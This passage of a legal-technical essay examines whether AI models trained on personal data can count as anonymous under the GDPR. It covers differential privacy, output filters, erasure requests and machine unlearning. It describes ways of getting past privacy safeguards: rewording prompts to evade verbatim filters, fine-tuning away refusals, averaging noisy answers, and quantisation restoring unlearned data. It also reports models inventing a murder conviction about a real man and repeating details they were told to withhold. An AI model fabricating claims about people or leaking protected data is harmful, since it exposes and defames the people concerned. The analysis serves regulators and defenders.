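These are the worst cases that each ε allows, and a particular training run may do better. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of reporting differential privacy is incomplete and potentially misleading, because the same ε and δ can describe many procedures, some of which leak much more than others. For example, if a developer adds normally distributed noise once, just enough for ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, an exact calculation caps the true-positive rate at about 8 per cent instead of 99.97. Gomez and colleagues recommend that developers instead report a single number, taken from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy, that describes the whole relation between true and false positives. Training with ε = 8 may therefore protect data better than the published figure guarantees. Even so, 8 per cent is about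 the rate that LiRA achieved with no protection in place.

The EDPB's opinion on AI models requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant "for any data subject". Differential privacy suits this requirement better than any other technique because its definition covers every possible D′, so the cap applies to the one patient with a very rare disease as much as to everybody else. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation do not require equal protection for everyone in a dataset. But if the likelihood of identification is too high for even one person, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the controller handles that person's data separately from the rest, which nobody can do with a set of weights.

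### Protecting a record is not protecting a person

Differential privacy compares two training sets that differ by one record, and the engineer decides what counts as a record. If a hospital trains on discharge letters and treats each letter as a record, patients with more letters have a weaker guarantee. With ε = 2 per letter, removing one letter can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e². Removing all the letters of a patient who has five can change it by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so that patient's guarantee is ε = 10. Chronically ill patients have the most letters and therefore the weakest guarantee.

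Practitioners call this choice the unit of privacy, and O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* cautions that in real deployments it may not correspond to an individual. Apple's guarantees for some Safari features, for example, cover single events. The blog Ted is writing things converts them into ε = 8 and ε = 16 per user per day, and notes that Apple also shuffles the data, which would probably lower these figures. Even so, ε adds up across days, so it is higher for a user's whole history. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a data release in which 99 per cent of users had a certain ε and the most active 1 per cent had less protection. A controller could not call such a release anonymous based on that ε, because the law protects the most active users too.

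In free text the unit is harder to choose, because one person's details turn up in other people's files. Suppose the hospital counts everything in one patient's file as a single record. This protects both the patient and a sister whose epilepsy appears only in that file. If her epilepsy appears in three relatives' files, her ε is three times as high, and the hospital may have no way of knowing.

### Reading a claim of differential privacy

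A company that sells software with differential privacy may promise that nobody can be re-identified. NIST, the US standards institute, issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) partly to help organisations judge such promises. The final version, published in March 2025, arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and lists privacy hazards, which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software.

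Near and Darais's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2023), the draft that this version replaced, explains that two systems with the same ε are not directly comparable if their δ or their unit of privacy differs. Differential privacy alone does not protect data while an organisation collects, stores and analyses them, and a breach that leaks the raw data cancels the guarantee. The draft also recommends using existing software libraries because differential privacy code, like cryptographic code, is easy to get wrong.

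A buyer may not get the information it needs for such a comparison. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) finds that ε ranges more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings. It supports a public register of these settings. A useful claim would include ε, δ, the unit of privacy and who still has the raw data. A regulator could then check the figures against the training code, and the developer could attack its own model to look for errors.

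### Language models trained with differential privacy

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, the one-billion-parameter model was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Each training step drew on about 518,000 sequences, which hid each one among many others, and the developers added noise of about 0.6 times the maximum length of one sequence's gradient.

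The guarantee applies to single sequences, so it is weaker for anyone whose details appear in more than one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. In the worst case, a short document therefore has ε = 14. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the post that announced the model, explains that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. It adds that protection per user would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom. If 40 news sites copied the story about the woman on the ferry, the formal guarantee would give her no useful assurance.

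The model leaked much less in testing than this worst case allows. The developers ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples and found no memorised text, even when they counted matches with small differences. Every earlier Gemma model they tested that was trained without differential privacy had memorised some. Like other tests of this kind, this one would have missed a paraphrase.

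The loss of quality is large. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, VaultGemma scored 39 per cent, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without the protection, scored 61 per cent. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the scores were 11 and 40 per cent. Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, and on HellaSwag it did worse than GPT-2, a 2019 model.

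Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less computation than applying it throughout training, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues point out that the original model may already have memorised personal details, and noise added during fine-tuning does not erase them. A hospital could truthfully call its fine-tuning private and still distribute weights that contain someone's telephone number from the original training data.

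Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how differentially private fine-tuning affects a model's factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with each 512-token sequence as the unit of privacy, then asked it to write articles on topics from the new material and measured what share of its claims the real articles supported. For AI products newer than the model, the share was 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning and 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy it was 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. On science articles, ordinary fine-tuning added 4 percentage points and the private versions about 1.5. The private models invented false facts, although the researchers had expected them to leave out rare ones. The noise flattens the probabilities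 of the next token, so wrong alternatives become more likely.

Human readers saw the same effect. Five graduate students checked claims from 30 pairs of articles by the ordinary model and the one with ε = 16. In the better half, they found support in the source for 54 per cent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 per cent of the private model's. The automatic scores for the AI articles at ε = 16 are less certain because the difference from ordinary fine-tuning was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic.

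This result matters legally as well as commercially, because the GDPR's accuracy requirement covers false statements about named people. A model that better protects the patients in its training set but makes more false statements about the people it describes shifts some of the risk from those patients to those people.

### Whether any ε can amount to anonymity

The best legal argument for differential privacy comes from the EDPB's comparison of results produced with and without a person's records. A footnote states this comparison in symbols very close to those of the definition above. If an inference about John Smith works in the same way with and without his records, it does not come from his data. Differential privacy replaces "in the same way" with "within a factor of e^ε, apart from δ". The two conditions get closer as ε gets smaller, provided that all of John Smith's records are left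 out.

The EDPB gives no figure for how close is close enough. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft guidelines, notes that they do not specify when to use differential privacy or any other technique. In its Responsible Technology Adoption Unit post, the ICO accepts that enough noise can make an output effectively anonymous if the organisation sets the privacy budget well, but tells organisations not to assume that it will.

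Another of the EDPB's footnotes offers a way to give ε a legal meaning. An inference counts against anonymity if it leaves the observer with a significantly different belief, one "on which an action could turn". At ε = 2, an insurer's suspicion could rise from 1 to 6.9 per cent, which may give it little reason to act, or from 50 to 88 per cent, which might well lead it to raise the premium. Whether ε = 2 is strict enough therefore depends partly on what plausible attackers already suspect, which a universal threshold would not account for. At ε = 0.1, a suspicion of 50 per cent can rise only to 52.5 per cent, and it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on that difference.

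An ε of well under 1 for each person, with a tiny δ, should therefore be enough for a model to count as anonymous, because no attacker could learn much more about that person from it than from a model trained without their data. An ε of 8 proves very little by itself, but the developer may still succeed by also presenting the exact relation between true and false positives, attack tests and limits on access. VaultGemma falls between these cases because its guarantee is strong for a person who appears in one sequence but weak for a person who appears in dozens, and the developer cannot tell how many people are in each group.

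### Whether the cost is disproportionate

Domingo-Ferrer argues that defences which reduce accuracy may be unnecessary, by which he means differential privacy. He says that with meaningful settings it can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, which would put European developers further behind. A small experiment supports his view that the defence may be unnecessary, but only for easy tasks. In *Effectiveness of L2 Regularization in Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Chandrinos, Loi and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Membership inference barely worked with or without differential privacy, because the model had not overfitted. Differential privacy reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points but had no measurable benefit. However, the experiment measured an average, so it would have missed a few exposed records.

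Domingo-Ferrer also compares two studies that disagree about ordinary remedies for overfitting. One found that they could give a better balance of privacy, accuracy and computation than differential privacy. The other found that only differential privacy prevented memorisation. He attributes the disagreement partly to the second study's method, which was to plant random sequences in the training data and try to recover them. Random sequences are outliers and easy to detect, so he considers the result too pessimistic. It does overstate the typical risk, but the EDPB's test covers every data subject, including outliers, so the planted sequences are closer to the legal question than the average is.

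Clipping and noise also reduce accuracy unevenly, because they remove patterns that only a few records share. The patients who most need protection may therefore get the worst predictions. Near and Darais warn that some differentially private techniques can create or magnify bias. A hospital that uses the discharge predictor for patients with rare diseases would have to weigh its duty to keep their data secure against the harm of a wrong prediction.

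These drawbacks are a good argument against making differential privacy compulsory, and the GDPR does not require it. But they are relevant only to the choice of safeguards, not to whether a model is anonymous. A developer that considers them too great can train without the noise and accept that the weights may be personal data, with the duties that follow.

### Lawful-looking surveillance

Other critics object to privacy-preserving techniques even when they work perfectly. In *You Still See Me*, Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) assume that nobody can identify anyone from the data or break the encryption, and argue that companies can then use these techniques to collect and combine more data than before. Their main example is a deal between Google and Mastercard, which used multi-party computation to combine data about their users. One company may know who saw an advertisement and the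 other who bought the product. Without exchanging lists, they learn something neither could learn alone. Yew and colleagues say the companies could claim that data protection law does not apply because no personal data changed hands.

They also worry that federated learning and homomorphic encryption blur responsibility. If the data never leave people's phones, a company can say that it never held any, which may leave the users, or nobody, responsible for the training. A model can also affect people who were not in its training data, because patterns in a population help a company to target individuals.

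The objection has less force under the GDPR than under laws that apply only when a company possesses data. Each party to such a match processes its identifiable customers' data by matching them. According to the EDPB, even processing whose only aim is to produce anonymous data needs a legal ground, and an exception under Article 9 if the data are sensitive. The EDPB also cites a Court of Justice ruling that an organisation that helps to decide why and how to process data can be a joint controller without access to them. A company that designs a federated system and decides what it is for would struggle to argue that it has no responsibility.

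Yew and colleagues do not blame the techniques. They describe a Boston project in which employers contributed wage data under multi-party computation, so that researchers could measure pay gaps by race and gender without seeing any one employer's figures. The participants knew in advance which data the researchers would use and which calculations they would run. The customers in the advertising case had no such agreement, and stronger encryption would not have provided one.

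The point about people outside the training data is harder to answer with any of these techniques. Near and Darais describe differential privacy as a promise that the outcome will be about the same whether or not a person contributes their data, so any harm that follows could have happened without their contribution. A discharge model can therefore meet that definition, however small its ε, and still let an insurer guess a man's illness from his age and medication. His protection has to come from rules on how the model is used.

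## Whether controls on outputs are enough

A developer that cannot remove a memorised sentence from a model's weights can still try to stop the model from outputting it. Output controls can also protect people who were never in the training data, whom differential privacy in training does not cover. Whether these controls are enough depends partly on when the harm to a person begins.

On one view, memorised data harms people only once it is disclosed, so the sentence about the woman on the ferry does her no harm while it stays in the model's weights on the hospital's server. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) explains this position by comparing memorised data with records in a system that nobody has yet queried or breached. On this view, the risk is real and the developer's job is to prevent disclosure. Output controls suit that job because a developer can add a filter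 without retraining the model and can block a new leak soon after hearing of it. The EDPB lists output filters among the safeguards that can help a controller rely on legitimate interest when it deploys a generative model.

On the other view, a filter changes what users see but not the model. If the weights contain personal data, the developer needs a legal ground for keeping them even if no output reveals the data, and anyone who gets a copy of the weights gets the data too. KC and colleagues take a middle position. They think memorisation already needs a legal ground, and that the harm becomes more serious as the information becomes accessible outside its original context. This fits the GDPR better than either extreme, because the regulation counts storage and disclosure as separate kinds of processing.

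### Why published weights defeat a filter

According to the EDPB's opinion on AI models, controls on outputs might lower the likelihood that someone obtains training data through queries, but they may have no effect on direct extraction. The EDPB's test for anonymity covers both routes, so a filter can help with only half of it.

A filter is usually a separate program between the model and the user, so if a hospital publishes its model's weights, people download the model without the filter. Developers often train refusals into the weights, so these come with the download. But anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals with further training or, instead of asking the model questions, compare the probabilities it assigns to different diagnoses.

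Filters matter more in the opinion when one company trains a model unlawfully and another deploys it on the basis of legitimate interest. In that case, the EDPB wants regulators to consider whether the developer built in filters or access limits that the second company cannot circumvent. A developer can offer such limits when it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights.

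### What each control misses

The most literal control stops a model from reproducing its training text word for word. The developer indexes every run of, say, ten tokens in the training data, and a program replaces any new token that would complete an indexed run before it appears. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked all verbatim copying, but the model still leaked training data. Prompts that asked for a slightly different style got round the filter, and sometimes the original prompts did too. A hospital's filter could stop "takes medication for depression" and let through "is on tablets for her depression", which tells an insurer just as much. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites the experiment as a warning that a defence can do well on a surface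 measure without protecting privacy.

A filter that blocks outputs matching the training data misses personal data that the model guesses correctly from clues in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* attributes most reported leaks to such guesses. A guessed email address may not appear in the training data, but mail sent to it still reaches the right person.

A second control looks for personal details, wherever they came from. Some detectors use patterns, such as an "@" for an email address or a run of 12 to 19 digits for a credit card. Others are trained models, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which labels each token in a text using the words on both sides of it. According to OpenAI figures repeated by Grepture, a software vendor, the filter found 98 per cent of the personal details in a public benchmark, and 94 per cent of what it flagged was correct.

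*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Security Boulevard, 2026) found far worse results. At its default setting, the tool found 10 per cent of the personal details in web pages and 38 per cent of those in health records. Tonic.ai, which ran the test, sells a competing product that scored much better, so the comparison between the two deserves some suspicion. The default rates are low, though, because OpenAI set the tool to flag only details it detects with fairly high confidence, since removing too much makes a text useless. Users can change the setting. At the rate for health records, a hospital that kept the default would miss 620 of every 1,000 personal details in its letters. Even a perfect detector of names and numbers would not flag the sentence about the woman on the ferry.

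Developers can also instruct a model not to reveal personal details. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues tested this on six models in *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026). They put invented details of 11 types into the prompt, told the model not to repeat them, and then asked for them 100 times per type. In a second version, they also asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows the average percentage of runs in which the details reappeared.

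| Model | Plain answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×22B | 92 | 99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 99 |
| Claude Opus | 46 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37 | 77 |
| o3 | 17 | 64 |

Llama 3.3 repeated an email address in 1 per cent of plain answers and in every step-by-step answer. These models are no longer current, and the researchers asked directly for the details, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. But the results show that an instruction that works for one style of question can fail completely for another.

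The same team tried four filters on the answers: a set of patterns, a small classifier based on word frequencies, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a second language model used as a judge. No filter was best across all models and lengths of reasoning. The patterns covered seven of the 11 types, but not names, sex, job titles or employers. The judge tended to echo its instructions and write at length, which risked leaking more, until the researchers restricted it to a fixed format.

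A system that refuses questions about private people must also decide who is private. A block on "Mia Müller" affects everyone with that name, including any who hold public office. Refusals work best against casual curiosity, since an insurer can get around the block by asking about the date and the ferry without giving a name.

Query limits help against attackers who need many attempts. If a passage appears once in ten million answers, someone limited to 100 queries a day would expect to wait about 270 years to see it. With 1,000 accounts, the expected wait falls to 100 days. If the passage appears once in 200 answers, it falls to two days with a single account. The insurer, who asks a well-informed question, may need only one attempt.

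The last control, for models that return scores, is to make the scores less precise. Membership inference relies on small differences in confidence, so the hospital could return "about a week" instead of 6.8 days with 97 per cent confidence. An attacker can recover part of what the rounding hides by changing the patient's details a little at a time and noting where the answer changes. The hospital could instead add random noise to the score, but if it draws new noise for every query, an attacker can reduce the error tenfold by repeating the query 100 times and averaging the results.

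Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, turn noisy answers into a formal guarantee for the person in the query. Their definition borrows the formula of differential privacy and replaces the two training sets with two inputs, *x* and *x′*, that lie within a chosen distance α of each other. For every group S of possible answers,

Pr[the answer to *x* is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the answer to *x′* is in S] + δ.

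Suppose the hospital sets α at two years of age and ε at 1, with δ at zero. Someone who sees only the predicted stay can barely tell a patient of 71 from one of 73. For patients six years apart, the guarantee weakens to ε = 3, and two independent answers about the same patient have a combined ε of 2. The more sharply a model's predictions change with its input, the more noise the guarantee requires and the less useful the answer becomes. Noise on the answer also doesn't hide the patient's details from whoever runs the model. To hide them, the doctor's computer would have to add noise to the details before sending them.

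### False statements about real people

A leak filter compares an answer with training text, a pattern or a list of names, so it may miss a false statement about a real person.

In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man with no public role who had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. The story was invented, but his home town and the number of his sons were right. noyb alleges a breach of Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, to restrict processing of the man's data in the meantime, and to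 impose a fine.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved by adding online search. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) accepts that ChatGPT stopped telling the murder story, but argues that the false data may still be in the model and that the GDPR covers internal data as much as shared data. noyb's first complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which OpenAI said it could not correct and could only block for certain prompts.

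noyb's argument works better for the date of birth than for the murders. A model may well have learned a wrong date that it gives again and again. Nobody has shown that the weights contain a false conviction. The model may have put the story together on the spot from the usual pattern of crime reports, and the correct details could be memorised or coincidental. If it did, there is no stored falsehood to erase, and the output is the right place to act. The trouble with acting there is that someone has to find the falsehood first. This man found it because he asked about himself, and most people never will. Online search helps those who have web pages about them more than those who have none.

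Whether an invented statement is personal data at all is also in dispute. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A crime story that a user requests, with a neighbour as the murderer, is not presented as true, while an answer to "Who is my neighbour?" is. The distinction makes sense for judging accuracy, but less for deciding whether the GDPR applies, since a story about a named neighbour can still harm him. Statements that look factual do seem to be personal data, because the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be pointless if false information could not be personal data.

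No regulator has decided either complaint. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the 2024 case, the Austrian authority first tried to broker a settlement and then concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case. The file reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still shows it as pending two years and five months after filing. The Irish authority also took the lead in the Norwegian case, which noyb lists as pending after one year and eight months.

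In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently created with X's Grok model and published without consent. The inquiry concerns the making and publishing of the images, so it can proceed without settling whether Grok's weights contain personal data.

### Guesses about a writer

A model can also work out facts about people from text that someone types in. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), which the EDPB cites among its evidence on inference, Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models real Reddit comments and asked for the writers' location, income, sex and other traits. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving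 manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Removing names and places from the comments did not reliably prevent such guesses. The models dated from 2023 and current ones are far more capable, so the 85 per cent figure probably understates the present risk.

Every output control described above would work poorly here. The answer "a woman in her late forties in Melbourne" repeats no training text and contains no name or number. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because the model uses general knowledge about Melbourne rather than anything it memorised about the writer. If the person asking knows who wrote the comments, the guess is personal data about her, and a guess about her health may be special-category data. A developer can train the model to refuse requests to profile a writer, but the model uses the same ability to answer harmless questions about where a text comes from.

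### Harm from steps that are each lawful

KC and colleagues define "compositional privacy harm" by three conditions. Each step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have happened without every step, and together the steps carry information out of the setting where the person shared it, against that setting's norms and with a real effect on that person.

In their example, national law allows a cancer survivor to keep her past diagnosis from insurers. She has switched on a chatbot's memory feature, and she tells the chatbot that she is afraid the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. She sends it, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. The chatbot company and the insurer never exchange data.

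An output filter would have no reason to stop the draft, which gives a user her own information at her own request. The case is weaker on the first condition. One could argue that the chatbot's operator had already breached purpose limitation by using something confided about illness to fill in a form, or that the insurer's software broke national law by acting on indirect signs of the diagnosis. KC and colleagues discuss both objections and reply that neither breach shows up until someone reconstructs the whole chain. In a second version, in the appendix, the insurer's system has access to the chatbot's memory. That version hardly meets their definition, because it is hard to see a legal ground for such access.

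The paper is a legal argument without experiments, so it doesn't measure how often such chains occur. Its remedy is still practical. The system would store each note with the setting in which the user gave it, and retrieve the note only in a similar setting. Unlike an output filter, this acts before the model writes anything.

### Scores and predictions

Some outputs are about a person by design. A predicted stay of 12 days for a named patient is personal data because it is about her, the ward uses it to plan her care, and it affects when she goes home. It remains personal data even if it is wrong.

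The Court of Justice considered such a figure in *SCHUFA Holding* on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving an unfavourable assessment from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The Court treated the scoring as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 generally prohibits such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent permits them.

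The judgment matters to anyone who sells predictions. If a company runs the discharge model and hospitals release patients more or less automatically on the basis of its score, the company may be taking the decision for the purposes of Article 22, even though a doctor signs the form. The EDPB's opinion on AI models refers to both Article 22 and the judgment. Filtering outputs would not protect the patient here, because the score is what the company sells. The patient's protection is the right to see the score, contest it and have a person review it.

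### What users type in

The GDPR covers a prompt about an identifiable person even if the model is anonymous, because receiving and storing the prompt is itself processing. A controller that relies on legitimate interest must also consider what users expect. The EDPB distinguishes between using someone's input to adapt the service to that person and using it to change the service for everyone. noyb says that ChatGPT changes the service for everyone by default, because it feeds user data back into training. If so, the woman's doctor could put her details into the next model by asking ChatGPT for help with a letter.

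People may also read prompts. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, connects this practice with the duty to name recipients, which the Court addressed in its *SRB* judgment. OpenAI would still have that duty if it removed users' names from the transcripts.

Output filters do little for these users, because the exposure starts when the operator receives the text. Ahrend and colleagues count anyone who later gets access to stored transcripts or logs as a possible attacker, and the model's reasoning in those records may repeat a card number that the final answer leaves out. The operator can keep prompts only briefly, restrict who reads them and leave them out of training. A hospital can also run a detector on its own computers to remove patients' details before sending a prompt. But a detector at the default setting that found 38 per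 cent of the details in health records would miss most of them.

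## What must happen to a model when data are erased or were used unlawfully

Suppose the woman who fell on the ferry learns that a chatbot can complete the sentence about her depression. A relative once told the story on a forum, and the developer scraped the page. A filter might stop the chatbot from repeating the sentence, but she wants the developer to erase it.

One of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR fits her case well, because the developer holds health data about her and probably has no exception that allows it. She could also object under Article 21 or, if the sentence is wrong, demand a correction under Article 16. The developer must answer within a month, or within three if requests are complex or numerous. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) treats requests about the dataset and requests about the model separately, and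 recommends that developers say which of the two their answer concerns.

### The training set

Before a developer can act on a person's request, it has to find her in the training data. A developer normally has no need to know who is in its training set, and the CNIL does not require it to keep names, faces or web addresses just to handle later requests. For example, a developer that blurred the faces in a photo collection does not have to keep the originals. If the developer can show that it cannot identify people, it may say so in its reply.

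She can then supply the missing information, such as the address of the forum page, a username or a photograph. The developer may use this information only to handle her request, and may ask for proof that the data are hers only if it has reasonable doubts. The CNIL suggests keeping an index of the scraped web addresses, which would make the page quick to find, but the GDPR does not require one.

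Under Article 19 the developer must also tell everyone who received the dataset about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends that developers log downloads, so that they know whom to tell, and use licence terms that require re-users to carry out the same erasure. Deleting one page does little if ten other sites copied its text, because models are most likely to memorise text that is repeated. A careful developer would search for the text as well as the page's address.

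The EDPB suggests two measures that go further than the law requires and can strengthen a developer's claim to a legitimate interest. The developer can leave a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, when deletion is still easy. It can also grant erasure even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies.

### The model

A person's rights extend to a model's weights only if the model is not anonymous. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. In a few designs the developer can find a person's data directly, for example in a support vector machine that stores some of its training cases, or in a database that a chatbot searches before it answers. In a neural network, nobody can yet identify the weights that hold a sentence about a particular person.

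The CNIL instead proposes testing whether the model has memorised a person's data. A developer that still has the training data searches it for her data, then checks whether the model has memorised what it found. A developer that has deleted the training data works from the kinds of data it used and queries the model with selected prompts. It may also ask her for prompts that she thinks reveal her data. The EDPB similarly proposes letting people report a leak and how to reproduce it. This is practical, but it requires the person to probe the model much as an attacker would. The result can also mislead her, because the output may have come from a web search that the chatbot ran, or the model may have made it up.

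If tests neither confirm nor rule out that a model has memorised a person's data, the CNIL recommends telling the person that it may have. A developer that cannot identify anyone in its data does not have to keep the training set just so it can retrain the model later.

If the model contains data about the woman on the ferry, the next step depends on proportionality. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the cost of acting. It also considers false statements, such as one that accuses a person of a crime or presents them as dead. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another, a model for insurers, trained on real claims, reveals the settlement that one claimant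 received, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The woman's case is closer to the claimant's, since she is a private person and the data concern her health.

The CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy and expects filters only where retraining would be disproportionate, whether temporarily or permanently. The developer may save up requests and retrain periodically, which weakens the argument that retraining costs too much. If retraining costs 2 million euros, doing it for one person may seem disproportionate, but for 4,000 people it costs 500 euros each. A developer that replaces its model every year anyway can leave a person's data out of the next one at almost no extra cost. It must then give users the new version, if necessary under a contract that requires them to switch.

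### When a filter may stand in

A filter can serve until the next training run, or replace retraining altogether, if the developer shows that it is effective and that users cannot circumvent it. The CNIL prefers a general rule that detects and masks personal details over a list of people who have made requests. With a list, an attacker could find out who objected by looking for names the chatbot refuses to discuss.

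A developer that publishes its weights cannot meet the condition that nobody can circumvent the filter. On a strict reading of the guidance, that developer must either retrain the model or justify refusing the request, and retraining does not change copies already downloaded. The CNIL therefore advises developers to encourage recipients to delete old versions. It also warns that if methods for removing data improve, a developer may later have to grant a request that it can now refuse.

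### Retraining everything, or only a part

*Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the EDPB (2025), describes the straightforward method of deleting the model, removing the person's data and retraining on the rest. It finds that this implements the rights effectively and works well for small models, but is very expensive for large ones. Retraining would therefore be easy for the hospital's discharge predictor but not for a general language model.

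In a review of unlearning methods, Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe how planning for deletion before training can reduce the retraining needed. The developer divides the data into blocks (shards), trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines their answers, for instance by averaging the predicted number of days. To remove one patient, the developer retrains only the sub-model trained on her record.

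Suppose the hospital has 50,000 patients, divided into 20 blocks of 2,500. One request then takes a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. Several requests at once will probably fall in different blocks, which reduces the saving. This calculation shows the effect for randomly spread requests.

| Requests handled together | Share of the work with 20 blocks | Share of the work with 100 blocks |
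|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 50 | 92 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 100 | 99 per cent | 63 per cent |

Using more blocks reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but with 100 blocks each sub-model is trained on only 500 patients, who may not include anyone with a given rare disease. The hospital also has to keep all of a patient's records in the same block, or a single erasure request will affect several blocks. The method is much less attractive for language models, because the operator would have to store and run every sub-model to produce one answer.

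### Changing the weights without retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. One common method calculates the change to the weights that would make the model better at predicting the woman's sentence, as in ordinary training, but moves the weights the opposite way. It alternates these steps with ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's general ability, and stops when the model no longer completes the sentence.

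Guo and colleagues, whose definition Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues reproduce, state the aim mathematically. For every group T of possible models,

e^−ε ≤ Pr[the unlearned model is in T] ÷ Pr[a model retrained without her record is in T] ≤ e^ε.

This is nearly the formula for differential privacy with δ at zero. A model trained with that protection therefore meets the definition for one deleted record without any change. The allowance grows with each deletion, however, and reaches 10ε after ten deletions from an unchanged model. Most unlearning methods for large language models offer no such guarantee, and their developers rely on tests.

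### Whether the forgotten data come back

Operators often compress a language model to run it on cheaper hardware by rounding each weight to one of a few values (16 if each weight has four bits). *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can undo unlearning. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.41. Both round to 0.4, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Unlearning tends to make small changes to preserve the rest of the model, and rounding usually erases changes smaller than half the gap between values. In some settings, compression restored more than 80 per cent of the forgotten knowledge.

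*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods of making a model forget data, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Models that had passed a deletion audit at 16 bits recovered forgotten content when compressed to four bits, but not to eight. No method combined thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression. When Khan and Sohel tried to increase that resistance, accuracy on material the model was meant to keep collapsed.

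That trade-off may not be permanent. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method that keeps word-for-word memorisation low after four-bit compression. The memorisation score stayed at about 0.9 on a test with books, but rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on news articles. The score for knowledge of the articles' content also rose, from about 19 to 29. Some of that knowledge may be guesses that a retrained model could also make, but the increase shows that compression still recovered some information.

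Further training can also restore forgotten knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) did this by briefly fine-tuning the model on a restricted dataset, without the original training text. It found that no other attack worked reliably, which is in tension with the results on compression. The methods and settings differ, and how much each method changed the weights may explain part of the disagreement.

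Someone can also bring the data back unintentionally. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data that did not include the forgotten content, and the content tended to return. Ideally, this does not happen to a model retrained without the data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied the mechanism in networks that had learned logical clauses. Training such a network on unrelated clauses after erasure moved its weights almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken.

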